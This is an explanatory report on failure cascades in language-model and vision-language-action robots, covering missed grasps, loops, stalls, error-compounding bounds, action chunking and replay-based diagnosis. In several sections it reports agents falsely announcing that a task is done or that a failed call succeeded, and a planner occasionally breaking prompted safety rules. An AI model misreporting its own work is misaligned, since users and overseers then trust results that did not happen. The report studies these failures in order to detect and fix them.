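# Failure cascades in robot agents: how one wrong action leads to loops, false completion or stalls, and how to recover

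## How a robot agent acts, and what a failure cascade is

A robot agent is a robot that takes an instruction in ordinary language, such as "move the milk from the fridge to the table", and chooses its own actions to fulfil it. The actions are usually chosen by a large neural network that was first trained on text and images and then connected to the robot's arm, wheels and cameras. These robots make mistakes at every stage, and one mistake can affect later actions. For example, a robot that misses its grasp and drives off anyway will do everything after that with an empty hand. A failure cascade is a run in which one wrong action makes later actions wrong or useless, so that the task fails.

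### The control loop

Every robot agent runs a control loop. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out and observes again until it ends the task or runs out of time. In *A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring*, Wang, Hosseinzadeh and Dayoub (2026) divide this loop into observing, acting, evaluating and deciding. Evaluating means checking whether the action worked. They argue that most grasping systems have no proper step for this, and that the robot instead plans a grasp, executes it once, and then either ends the task or relies on outside supervision. Engineers call this open-loop execution.

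To bring the milk to the table, the robot has to drive to the fridge, open the door, find the carton, grasp it with its gripper, lift it out, drive to the table and put it down. Each step has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action can work. The gripper must be empty before it can grasp the carton, and it must hold the carton before it can put it down. Planning researchers write this in formal notation. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a state s is a set of facts, and an action a is available only if pre(a) ⊆ s, meaning all its preconditions are in s. Carrying out the action changes s to (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), which removes the facts that the action makes false and adds the facts that it makes true. For example, grasping the milk removes "gripper empty" and adds "gripper holds milk".

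If the gripper closes on air a few centimetres to the left of the carton, neither fact changes in the fridge itself. The robot's own record may still change, depending on how engineers built the robot and what data its sensors provide.

### Two designs and their mixtures

In one common design, a language-model planner chooses from a set of high-level skills, such as "open fridge", and conventional robot software carries out the movements. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as the planner. The model reads a snapshot of the scene as short statements, such as "the object is on table 1". It has a single tool that changes the world, with eight settings: navigate, move the arm, perceive, pick, place, insert, listen and speak. Conventional software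 finds the path, recognises the object and computes the grasp, so the model doesn't handle joint angles or raw geometry. A planner like this would complete the milk task in perhaps a dozen decisions.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a learned policy that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, rather than choosing actions from a menu. It often produces an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before the policy decides again. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the policy that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 50 simulated household tasks. Because the list of tasks was fixed, the team replaced the written instruction with a learned code for each task. The policy takes in images from three cameras, predicts 30 movements, compresses the first 26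 into 20 steps, runs those at 30 steps a second and then predicts again. It therefore makes a new decision about every two thirds of a second, slightly less often while the gripper is opening or closing, which adds up to around 600 decisions in a task of six and a half minutes. Its winning score was 26%, on a measure that gives credit for partly finished tasks.

The planner produces a readable trace of a few decisions, while the VLA executes hundreds of movements with no stated reason. In slides on their system, Lima and colleagues present this transparency as a strength of the planner and call VLAs' inner workings opaque and hard to verify. They are defending their own design, but this point is hard to dispute.

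Many recent systems mix the two. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes robots in which one model selects the next subtask and a learned policy carries it out. It also covers a newer arrangement in which a general-purpose model controls the arm directly. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this without any task-specific training and succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average. The best trained robot policy in that comparison reached 19.34%, and π0.5, the VLA that the BEHAVIOR winners built on, reached 6.91%.

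### What the robot learns after it acts

After the gripper closes without gripping anything, the robot may get a new camera image, a message that the action worked or failed, readings from its joints and force sensors, or no feedback.

When the only feedback is an image, the model has to work out for itself what its action did. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, test agents this way with VIGIL, a benchmark of 1,000 simulated household episodes. After each action the agent gets one first-person picture and isn't told whether the action succeeded. The milk robot would have to work out from the picture that the carton is still on its shelf. Chen and colleagues then reran ten models with two yes-or-no signals added, one for "too far away" and one for "path blocked". Nine of the ten reached the goal more often, by 2.6 to 13.9 percentage points, even though neither signal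 carries any information about the goal. The tenth reached it less often, by 0.6 points.

Robots that call skills usually get a message back. In the system of Lima and colleagues, every skill returns a short text: success, failure, or a reason such as an unreachable pose. They warn that without this text the language model may invent a plausible but false cause. But the message can report only what the skill checked. If "pick" returns success as soon as the arm has finished moving, the planner gets no sign that the milk is missing. Simulation can hide this problem entirely. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) gave language models a simulated arm whose grab tool attaches an object to the hand if the hand is close enough and otherwise reports failure, so a miss is always reported. Their models often replanned after failed actions without human help, but that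 may not carry over to a real fridge.

Joint and force readings are the most direct evidence of a grasp. A gripper that has closed all the way is holding nothing, so *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) counts an object as held only if the gripper stops short of closing fully. During transport, the controller in *FoRe* (2026) registers a failed grasp when the force has dropped to a threshold near zero while the command to grip is still active. It checks the command because force also drops when the robot lets go on purpose. These readings are noisy, though. Wang and colleagues built a monitor called Watchdog that converts gripper signals into one of six labels (success, empty, slip, weak, stall or timeout). In controlled trials it recognised 43 of 50 empty grasps and wrongly labelled 5 of 50 good grasps as empty.

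Sometimes a robot gets no feedback. A VLA gets no new image in the middle of an action chunk, and an open-loop robot gets no signal at the end of whether its action succeeded. A robot can also receive an image and ignore it. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that when a bottle of salad dressing was removed from the scene, the VLA still reached for the spot where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper there, even though the camera image showed that the bottle was gone.

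### Three ways the milk task can end badly

Suppose the robot has grasped air and nothing has corrected the mistake. It may enter a behavioural loop, repeating the same action or short sequence without progress. For example, it may keep opening its gripper and closing it on the same patch of air until time runs out. It may instead produce a false completion, reporting that the task is done when it is not. In this case, it might drive to the table, open its empty gripper over it and announce that the milk is there. Or it may stall, making no progress but not repeating a pattern either, as when it stays in front of the open fridge with its gripper shut and does nothing more.

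Loops, false completion and stalls all occur in published tests. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) records a robot that picked up a dog figurine and then drove back and forth between two desks, eight moves in a row, until it had used up its step budget. Its compressed memory did not record that it had already inspected both desks. Chen and colleagues found that models reported success when they had made no progress. Larchenko and colleagues report that one of the most common failures across their tasks was closing the gripper on empty air. The robot then got stuck because its training data contained almost no examples of reopening the gripper after such a miss.

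Terms vary between authors. *FIT-MAC* (2026) uses "stalled execution" for a robot that reaches for the right bowl, fails to grasp it and repeatedly tries again. Under this report's definitions, that is a behavioural loop.

### What counts as a cascade

In a failure cascade, a wrong action makes later actions go wrong, and the task fails as a result. Several other problems look similar in a video of the run.

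Some failures have no later consequences. If a force reading reveals the empty grasp and the second attempt works, the robot loses a few seconds and the milk still reaches the table. In another harmless case, Shaji and colleagues asked models to put "all the objects" on the shelf, and many tried to pick up the television. The grab tool reported failure, and the models then shelved the mug, the box and the cube correctly.

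Other runs fail through many small errors, none of which caused the rest. Larchenko and colleagues list the accumulation of small prediction errors over thousands of timesteps among the main difficulties of long tasks. A useful test for a cascade is whether correcting one action alone would have rescued the run. It probably would have for the robot that drove off without the milk, but not for an arm that drifted a fraction of a millimetre at every step. Real runs can contain both kinds of failure. Drift may have brought the gripper to the left of the carton, for example, and then the result of the test depends on how finely the run is divided into actions.

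The third case is a task that was impossible from the start. If there was no milk in the fridge, closing the gripper on air did not cause the failure, and the same goes for the missing salad dressing. But if an early mistake makes a feasible task impossible, for example by knocking the carton out of the arm's reach, that is a cascade. Larchenko and colleagues report that limited reach sometimes made completion impossible, especially after unsuccessful grasps.

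### Choosing wrongly and executing badly

A robot's action can be wrong because it chose the wrong thing to do or because it executed the right choice badly. A robot asked for milk makes the first kind of error if it takes the orange juice, and the second if it reaches for the milk but fails to grasp it. *FIT-MAC* shows an example of each. One robot, told to take the bowl next to the cookie box, grasps the bowl next to the ramekin, while another identifies the right bowl but repeatedly fails to pick it up. Both runs count as failures, so a success rate alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of error.

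An empty gripper and a grip on the wrong object call for different remedies. A force sensor can detect an empty gripper, but not that the robot has picked up the orange juice by mistake, because the grip itself is good. Wang and colleagues therefore pair their gripper monitor with an optional visual check on whether the robot has picked up the intended object. The scoring instructions in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) also distinguish whether the gripper touched anything, whether it touched the wrong object, whether it touched the right one, and whether it closed around the right one.

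Some evidence suggests that the two respond differently to training. The *RoboHarness-RL* experiments compared a policy before and after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Failed episodes in which the robot never closed its gripper, or never placed an object it was holding, fell from 58 to 8. Those in which it closed the gripper but held nothing fell only from 20 to 18. The counts are small, but they fit the idea that training taught the policy what to attempt more than how to grip.

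In a VLA, it is harder to distinguish a wrong choice from a badly executed movement, because one network produces both. When the arm moves toward the space beside the carton, an observer cannot always tell whether the policy misidentified the target or misjudged the distance. Larchenko and colleagues labelled failures by hand in 15 of their 50 tasks. They attributed about a third to poor dexterity; the next most common causes were doing steps in the wrong order and general confusion. They could not identify a cause for some failures.

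### A language-model robot at work

The trials of Lima and colleagues illustrate these distinctions on a real robot. Their indoor robot, Mobipick, has one arm on a mobile base and worked among three tables of tools. An outdoor farm robot, Valdemar, ran the same planner in simulation. The team moved the system from one robot to the other in about a day, largely by rewriting the prompt and connecting the new robot's skills. The trials were proofs of concept without success rates, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The planner used o3, a model from April 2025, and newer models may do better.

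In one trial, a user asked the Mobipick robot for any tool "I can use to screw with". The planner chose a screwdriver over a power drill because it was lighter, despite a note in its prompt that the screwdriver was harder to grasp. The planned movement would have driven the arm into the table, so a person pressed the emergency stop. The planner checked for events, found that the arm could not move, and waited. Once the stop was released, it tried to get the screwdriver again, and switched to the drill only when the user asked for it. Without a person in the room, this bad choice might have become a cascade.

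By luck, other errors did no harm. Mobipick sometimes put objects down without checking for free space on the table. During a long task to move everything to table 2, it placed a box there based on an old observation, which worked because the table still had plenty of room. The robot could not directly sense whether its gripper held anything, so the planner had to keep track, and it would have had difficulty detecting a failed attempt to grasp a milk carton. Occasionally the planner explained how to do a feasible task without having the robot move.

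The planner on Valdemar gave mixed responses to impossible requests. It refused the command "Fly to Paris" and explained that it could not fly. It also refused to do a somersault, but then offered driving patterns that were just as impossible.

The planner found out about outside events only when it checked for them between actions. If the battery ran low just after a long drive started, the robot could keep moving away from its charger until the drive ended. Although the prompt specified when to check and gave examples, the planner checked irregularly, sometimes several times in quick succession. Lima and colleagues often had to repeat safety rules in several parts of the prompt, and the planner still occasionally broke them on long tasks.

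## How one wrong action affects the actions that follow

When a robot's gripper misses a milk carton, the mistake lasts about a second, but it can affect later actions in several ways. The carton may have moved. The robot's record may now include a grasp that never happened, or the failed attempt may remain in the language model's input for every later choice. The arm may be in a position that was not in its training data. If the grasp was part of an action chunk, the robot will run the rest of the chunk before it takes in a new image. Several of these problems can occur in one run.

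### The world no longer fits the plan

A robot must be holding the milk to put it down, so after a missed grasp, the milk will still be in the fridge even if the robot carries out every later step perfectly.

Recovery is easiest when the gripper misses the carton without moving it, because the robot only has to open its gripper and try again. If the fingers push the carton behind the juice, the robot needs a step that its plan didn't contain, such as moving the juice aside. If they knock the carton to the floor, the arm may not be able to reach it.

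A partly successful grasp can cause a failure later in the task. *GuidedVLA* (2026) describes grasps slightly off centre, from which the object slipped once the arm began to lift. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) traces some failed insertions to bags that the robot had gripped at a poor angle. Incompletely inserted bags appeared in 15% of the failed episodes, and poor or failed grasps also appeared in 15%. The error categories overlap, so these percentages don't show how many insertions failed because of the grasp. In these tests, the team removed each bag at the end of its episode, whether or not the robot had packed it, so a dropped bag could not get in the way of the next one. On a line without such resets, the same bad grip could do more harm.

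### The robot records a success that did not happen

A planner usually keeps a record of the situation, as a list of facts or as notes in its prompt. If it assumes each action worked when it updates the record, the record becomes wrong at the first failure. For example, if the robot reaches for the milk and misses, the record will contain "gripper holds milk" even though the gripper is empty.

The planner now checks preconditions against a record that is wrong, though each of its steps is correct given that record. It allows "drive to the table" and "put down milk" because both look possible. It rules out "grasp milk", the one action that would help, because grasping requires an empty gripper and the record lists the gripper as full. After the put-down, the planner adds "milk on table" to the record, and the goal appears to be met.

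A skill that reports success too readily can create a false entry, and so can a model that misreads a correct message. *PAIR* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents rather than robots, lists this misreading and the use of outdated information among four common failures in deployed systems. In one of its examples, an agent claims that a call to a program succeeded when the reply indicated failure. In the milk task, the robot would be using outdated information if it kept a note that the carton is on the top shelf after seeing it on the bottom one. Learned policies keep no such list of facts, but they can behave similarly. In the LIBERO-RECOVER tests, covered later, some move an empty gripper to the target.

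One new image of the gripper would correct the robot's record, but only if the control loop makes the robot take that image and update the old entry when the two conflict.

### The error stays in the model's history

A language-model planner normally takes a text record of the whole run so far as input when choosing its next action. That record includes its own mistakes, and there is good evidence that mistakes in the record can make further mistakes more likely.

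The clearest experiment tested language models without a robot. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave the models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, fewer than half the runs of the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of mistakes.

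To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so the drop can't come from an old error carried forward in the sum. They call the effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled text with more errors. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which stayed almost perfect over 100 turns when the history was correct, got worse as the share of errors rose.

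Reasoning models write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, and learn to do so by trial and reward. Qwen3 models in this mode were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations: training by reward may weaken the tendency to continue the text, and each turn's thinking starts afresh because the software removes earlier thoughts from the history. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not prevent the effect, and asking them to recheck earlier answers gave mixed results. Many current planners are reasoning models, so the effect may matter less for them than the main result suggests.

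It is uncertain how far any of this applies to household robots. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and judged that about 48% of those in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, resembled self-conditioning, though they concede that such judgements are subjective. In one of their examples, an agent's notes kept omitting which objects it had visited, so poor record-keeping could explain the failure equally well.

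*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines a narrower form of the problem, in which small language models repeat a call they have just seen fail. It cites Xu and colleagues, who found that the more often a sentence appears in a model's context, the more likely the model is to repeat it. It also cites Zenkri and Brock, who made an agent's observations worse on a mechanical puzzle and found that its success rose by a factor of up to 2.85. They attributed the improvement to fewer repetitive loops.

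Deleting a failed attempt from the agent's record doesn't always help. Keeping only the most recent turns did help in the running-sum task, but that task has no outside world that could also have gone wrong. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) makes this objection, and separates the effects of the record from those of the world by restoring the world while leaving the record in place. It also cites an experiment in which deleting the failed step and retrying from a clean context produced the most repeats of the failed call and no gain in task success. This makes sense for the milk robot. The line "grasp failed" may make the model more likely to repeat the failed grasp, but it may also be the only evidence that the carton isn't where the robot expected it, and without that evidence the robot has no reason to reach anywhere else.

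### The robot enters situations its training did not cover

A VLA that sees only the current image has no written history to copy from, but a wrong action can leave it with an image unlike those it was trained on. Most learned robot policies come from imitation learning, in which an expert, usually a person steering the robot, demonstrates the task and the policy learns to choose the same actions. Experts seldom fail on purpose, so few demonstrations show a gripper that has closed on nothing. The policy therefore has few examples of what to do next, and another poor action takes the robot into an even less familiar situation. The stuck grippers of the BEHAVIOR Challenge winners, described in the previous section, are an example.

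Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost, π the learned policy and π\* the expert. At each of the T steps there is a chance of about ε that the policy leaves the expert's path. Nothing is known about how it behaves after that, so the bound has to allow for the full cost on every remaining step, of which there may be nearly T. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the extra cost can be as high as 4. If each error cost only the step on which it happened, it would be 0.2.

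Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that this bound is tight, meaning that there are problems where the cost really does grow with the square of the length. They then prove a second one:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε.

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the policy reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. If the policy takes any single action in any of these situations and the expert then finishes the task, the total cost is at most u higher than if the expert had acted from that situation onward.

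The proof uses a series of runs to show that u limits how much one wrong action can worsen the result. In the first run, the expert chooses every action. In the second, the policy chooses the first action and the expert chooses the rest. The policy chooses one more action in each later run, until it chooses them all. Neighbouring runs therefore differ only in who chooses one action. The two choices disagree with probability ε on average, and a disagreement makes the result worse by at most u. Adding up the T differences between neighbouring runs gives a bound of uTε.

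For a clean miss in the fridge, u is small because the expert would open the gripper, reach again and close it, which might take three steps. With T = 20 and ε = 0.01, the bound is then 0.6. If a careless movement can knock the carton onto the floor and out of reach, even the expert loses every remaining step, so u is close to T and the bound is back near 4. Because u has to cover the worst single action, one fragile object can raise it for the whole task.

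A small u means only that the expert could recover, so the robot must still learn how. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the policy act and records the situations it gets into. The expert labels each situation with the right action, and DAgger retrains the policy on the old and new data together. In the milk task, the expert would have to label images of an empty closed gripper with "open it". The original tests used a text-recognition task, a racing game and Super Mario Bros., so they show that the method works but provide little evidence about grasping.

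### Small deviations in continuous movement

These bounds fit a planner that picks actions such as "open fridge" from a menu, because each choice either matches the expert's or doesn't. An arm movement almost never matches exactly, since it may be a millimetre off or slightly too fast. If ε still counted every mismatch as an error, it would be close to 1 and the bounds would be useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that error can grow much faster than T², even in stable systems, where the effect of a small push dies away quickly on its own. If a smooth policy without randomness doesn't know exactly how the system responds, its error can exceed its error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their proof uses two possible systems that look the same in the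 demonstrations, where the expert behaviour for one would destabilise the other. Whatever the policy learns, it makes small errors grow in at least one of them. In a simulation of such a case, random commands, or no commands at all, eventually did better than every learned policy.

This is a mathematical worst case, and an ordinary kitchen robot may be far from it. The proof doesn't cover policies that commit to several movements at once or policies whose randomness depends strongly on the situation. Plain imitation also works if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough. But if the physical system is unstable, so that small disturbances grow, no method that learns only from unaided expert runs can avoid the problem in every case.

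Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) studied two of these ways to limit compounding error in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the system is stable without feedback and the robot executes long enough action chunks, the error over the whole run is at most a constant multiple of the error on the training data, regardless of the task's length. Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller holds the hand near whatever position the policy requests. Zhang and colleagues warn that chunking "is not a silver bullet", and for systems without that stability they propose slightly disturbing the expert's movements during some demonstrations while recording the undisturbed commands, so that the data include the expert's corrections.

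### The rest of the action chunk runs before the robot looks

A drawback of chunking is that the robot can't correct a mistake until the chunk ends. If the gripper misses the milk carton on the fifth movement of a 20-movement chunk, the arm still makes the other 15, lifting and withdrawing as though it held the carton. At 30 movements a second, these take half a second, and lifting an empty gripper does no harm. But if the gripper has caught the carton by one corner, the arm may fling it across the shelf before the next image arrives.

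A planner that calls whole skills has the same problem on a larger scale, as the low-battery example from Lima and colleagues showed.

Surprisingly, robots that look less often can succeed more often. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of policy on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. A policy that chose a single movement from the current image succeeded in 68.9% of attempts. One that carried out chunks, or several movements chosen at once, succeeded in 89.2%. One that chose a new movement at every step, but from an image several steps old, succeeded in 94.0%. This last policy did best even though it decides at every step, which suggests that chunks don't help by reducing the number of decisions.

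Lazzati and colleagues explain that the robot had strayed less from the expert's path a few moments ago, so an older image looks more like the training data and the policy predicts better from it. They prove that, for smooth systems, the worst-case error of a policy using the current image can grow as 2^H over H steps. With chunks or a delay of k steps, it grows no faster than (k + 1)^(H/k). For H = 20 and k = 10, these are about a million and 121. The gap is far smaller for arms that receive absolute positions as commands, where the growth is roughly H² with the current image and H²/k with chunks or a delay.

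Acting on old images didn't always work as well as chunking. On Tool Hang, a precise simulated task, the single-movement policy succeeded in 28.0% of attempts, the delayed policy in 51.6% and the chunked policy in 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues found that a chunked policy in effect combines many predictors, each using an image of a different age. They also found that choosing the delay at random at every step recovered most of the gap (71.8%).

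These results concern small deviations that build up gradually. A missed grasp is abrupt, since a difference of one millimetre can decide whether the gripper holds the object. The assumption of smoothness is hardest to defend there. Shortening the chunks to catch missed grasps sooner may make the arm less accurate everywhere else. In theory, a builder can avoid this trade-off by keeping the chunks at their original length and interrupting them when a gripper sensor detects a miss.

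### Why the same miss ends in a loop, a false completion or a stall

The same failed grasp can lead to a loop, a false completion or a stall, depending on the feedback the robot gets and its stopping rule.

A failed action becomes a loop when the robot can tell that it has failed but nothing makes the next attempt different. Suppose a robot fails to grasp a carton, and its VLA takes only the current image as input and contains no randomness. If the carton hasn't moved and the gripper reopens, the camera shows the same scene, so the VLA produces the same movement until time runs out. *VILAS* (2026) reports something close to this in fruit picking, where in some trials the gripper kept opening and closing at the target without completing a grasp. A language-model planner can also get stuck in a loop, even if it remembers its attempts. Albinhassan and colleagues found that three models fell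 into persistent loops in 43.5% to 58% of simulated household tasks. More accurate feedback won't end such a loop, but limiting the number of identical attempts and then trying a different approach angle might.

False completion occurs only if the feedback doesn't show the miss or the stopping rule doesn't account for it. If "pick" reports success after the miss, and the run ends when the planner marks its last step as done, the robot will report a delivery that never happened. A retry limit doesn't help here because the robot never retries. The stopping rule can also check too little of the task. *GuidedVLA* mentions a policy that poured correctly but skipped the later step of returning the tool. A rule that checked only the pour would have counted that run as complete.

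A stall can begin when the robot checks its gripper before driving off and finds it empty. The check rightly blocks the drive, but if the program has no instruction for what to do next, or waits without a time limit for a signal that never comes, the robot stays in front of the open fridge. Learned policies can stall without such a check. *Agentic Scene Policies* (2025) describes VLAs that hovered around the correct object without grasping it, and suggests poor depth perception or excessive caution about collisions as possible causes.

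Work by Lazzati and colleagues suggests another possible cause. People who demonstrate a task often pause when grasping an object, perhaps to make sure of their grip. A policy whose only input is the current image has no record of how long it has waited, so at each step it predicts "wait" with some probability and "move" otherwise. In their drawer-opening example, this made the policy deviate from the demonstrations at the handle. The same effect could plausibly keep a gripper still at the carton, though they did not test for stalls.

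### Where the first error comes from

In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim (2026) ask why a capable policy makes the first mistake. They define an action hallucination as a movement that breaks a physical constraint, for example by passing through a solid object. A plan hallucination is a whole sequence of movements that breaks such a constraint or fails to reach the goal. A missed grasp may not break a physical constraint, but the run is a plan hallucination if it ends without the milk.

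This argument applies to policies that start from random noise and turn it into a movement, as many current VLAs do. Nearby noise values produce nearby movements. Suppose a jar stands in front of the carton, and the arm can reach past it on the left or the right. If some noise values send the arm left and others send it right, some values in between must send it into the jar. More training data can't entirely remove these in-between values. To avoid the jar, the policy can give up one side, or it can first choose a side as a separate yes-or-no decision and then generate the movement.

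Grasping also requires precision. Only a narrow range of movements brings the fingers to the right place, and the policy must concentrate its probability on those movements. If the permitted error halves in three independent directions, that range becomes eight times smaller and the policy must be eight times more concentrated. According to Soh and Lim, this is one reason policies that refine a movement over many small steps do well at tasks involving contact.

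The length of the task also limits the chance of success. An action counts as progress if it is physically valid and leaves the goal reachable in the steps that remain. A missed grasp still counts if there is time for another try. Let γₜ be the policy's best chance of progress in any situation with t steps to go and the goal still within reach. The chance of success over T steps is then at most γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γ_T. If every γ is 0.99, a planner that makes 12 decisions can succeed in at most 89% of runs, and a vision-language-action (VLA) policy that makes 600 can succeed in at most about 0.2%. Using the same γ for both is unfair to the VLA, because a single small movement rarely puts the goal out of reach, so its γ should be much closer to 1.

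To counter this, Soh and Lim recommend checking and replanning at the end of each skill, which divides one long task into several short ones. But the checks can fail too. If a checker wrongly accepts a bad plan 2% of the time and the robot proposes up to ten plans, the chance of accepting a bad one can reach 20%. These results are theoretical, supported by small demonstrations, and they assume that the policy knows the state of the world perfectly, so perception errors would add to the risk of failure.

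### A simple model of errors and recovery

A short formula shows how much recovery is worth. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the robot makes an error on each with chance e, and that it recovers from an error with chance ρ. A step ruins the run only if the robot errs and doesn't recover, which has probability e(1 − ρ). The chance of finishing the task is therefore

(1 − e(1 − ρ))ⁿ.

If a robot has a 5% chance of error at each of 20 steps and never recovers, it succeeds in about 36% of runs. This rises to 47% if it has a 25% chance of recovering from each error, and to 78% if that chance is 75%. For a given number of steps, the success rate depends only on e(1 − ρ), where e is the chance of error per step and ρ is the chance of recovery. A robot that recovers from half of its errors therefore succeeds as often as one that makes half as many and recovers from none.

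Sinha and colleagues use the version without recovery to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success falls below one half. With a 5% chance of error at each step, that happens at step 14. If the agent also has a 75% chance of recovering from each error, it happens at step 56.

Measured values of ρ are hard to find. In simulated household tests by Albinhassan and colleagues, runs with at least one failed action still succeeded 5.4% of the time with a 4-billion-parameter model and 37.9% of the time with a 27-billion-parameter model. These figures describe whole runs, which may contain several failures, so the chance of recovering from any single failure could be higher.

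The formula assumes that e and ρ stay the same at every step, regardless of what happened before. A cascade breaks this assumption of independence, because even a repaired error may leave the carton in an awkward place or a failed attempt in the model's history. If the first error raises the chance of an error on every later step from 5% to 20%, the success rate of the robot that recovers from 75% of its errors falls from 78% to about 64%, even though its recovery rate hasn't changed. If recovery also becomes harder after the first error, its success rate falls further. Soh and Lim's bound doesn't need independence, because it uses the best chance in any situation at each step, but for the same reason it gives only an upper limit.

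Dependence between errors can also make the formula underestimate success. If a log has five errors per hundred actions, but they come in groups of five that each start with one bad grasp, using e = 0.05 gives a predicted success rate of 36% over 20 steps without recovery. Only about one action in a hundred starts a group, however, so roughly 82% of runs would contain no error. The useful value for e is the rate of first errors. Measuring it requires going through the failed runs to find the action where each one started to go wrong.

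## Finding the wrong action that caused a failure

To find the action where a run went wrong, an engineer needs a log of the run and, ideally, a way to restart it from the middle. The robot's final state is rarely enough to identify the mistake. A robot standing at the table without the milk may have missed the carton, dropped it on the way or never opened the fridge. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a paper on diagnosing language-model agents, makes the same point about software, where one outcome can have several causes that require different fixes.

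### Recording and replaying a failed run

The log should cover what the robot observed, did and claimed. Observations include camera images, force readings and the messages that skills return. Claims include everything the robot told its user and every entry it made in its own record, such as "gripper holds milk". If the robot makes that entry just as the gripper sensor shows the fingers fully closed, with nothing between them, the engineer knows when the record became wrong. A replay also requires the simulator's saved state and the model's full input at each step.

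The engineer then reads the log from the start and marks the first action that departs from a workable way of doing the task. Gripping the carton from an unusual side doesn't count if the robot can still get the milk to the table.

Next, the engineer restores the situation just before the marked action, replaces that action with a correct one and lets the robot choose everything that follows. The engineer also runs a second set of replays from the same point with the original action. If the corrected replays succeed much more often, the original action contributed to the failure.

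The replacement has to correct only the mistake. If the robot reached for the orange juice instead of the milk, the replacement is a reach for the milk, and if it missed a grasp, the replacement is a grasp with the fingers in the right place. Placing the carton directly in the gripper would change too much, because it would also remove any difficulty the robot would have had even with a correct grasp.

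### The decisive error

The decisive error is the earliest action whose correction, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned failure into success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a definition of this kind for teams of language-model agents. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with action t corrected and the rest played out again. For a failed run, the decisive error is then at step

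t\* = min { t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

In some failed runs, correcting any single action would not save the run. Suppose the robot misses the carton, but would have set it down half over the table's edge if it had grasped it. Correcting only the grasp would still lead to the bad put-down, and the gripper would still be empty if only the put-down were corrected. The run would succeed only with both corrections.

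The definition also assumes that a replay always ends the same way, whereas most robot agents contain some randomness. With chance involved, the useful quantity is the change in the probability of success when only one action changes:

Δₜ = P(success | hₜ, aₜ\*) − P(success | hₜ, aₜ).

Here hₜ is everything before step t, including the states of the kitchen and the robot's memory, aₜ is the action the robot took, and aₜ\* is the correct one. The decisive error is then the earliest action for which Δₜ exceeds a threshold that the engineer sets in advance.

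### An example with 20 replays

Suppose the robot takes nine steps to fetch the milk. It drives to the fridge, opens it, finds the carton, tries to grasp it and misses (step 4), pulls back its arm, closes the door, drives to the table (step 7), opens its gripper and reports success. An engineer has saved checkpoints before steps 4 and 7, and replays each version 20 times.

With the original action in place, 3 of 20 replays succeed at either checkpoint, because the robot occasionally notices its empty gripper and goes back. With a correct grasp at step 4, 14 of 20 succeed. At step 7 the correction is to look at the gripper before driving off, and 6 of 20 succeed. The estimates are therefore

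Δ₄ = 14/20 − 3/20 = 0.55 and Δ₇ = 6/20 − 3/20 = 0.15.

The missed grasp is the better explanation for the failure. Correcting it doesn't make every run succeed, since the robot can still drop the carton or put it in the wrong place. The look at step 7 comes late, so the robot must reopen the fridge and grasp again with less time left.

Twenty replays give only rough estimates. The 95% interval for Δ₄ runs from about 0.30 to 0.80, which is wide but well above zero. For Δ₇ it runs from about −0.10 to 0.40, so the correction at step 7 may not help. The engineer would need about 120 replays of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 15% to 30%.

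A third set of replays from step 4 is also worth running, with the robot choosing its own grasp again. If the robot succeeds in 13 of 20 attempts, the original miss was mostly bad luck. If it succeeds in only 3, it makes this mistake nearly every time, and retraining it or changing the grasp routine is more urgent than a retry.

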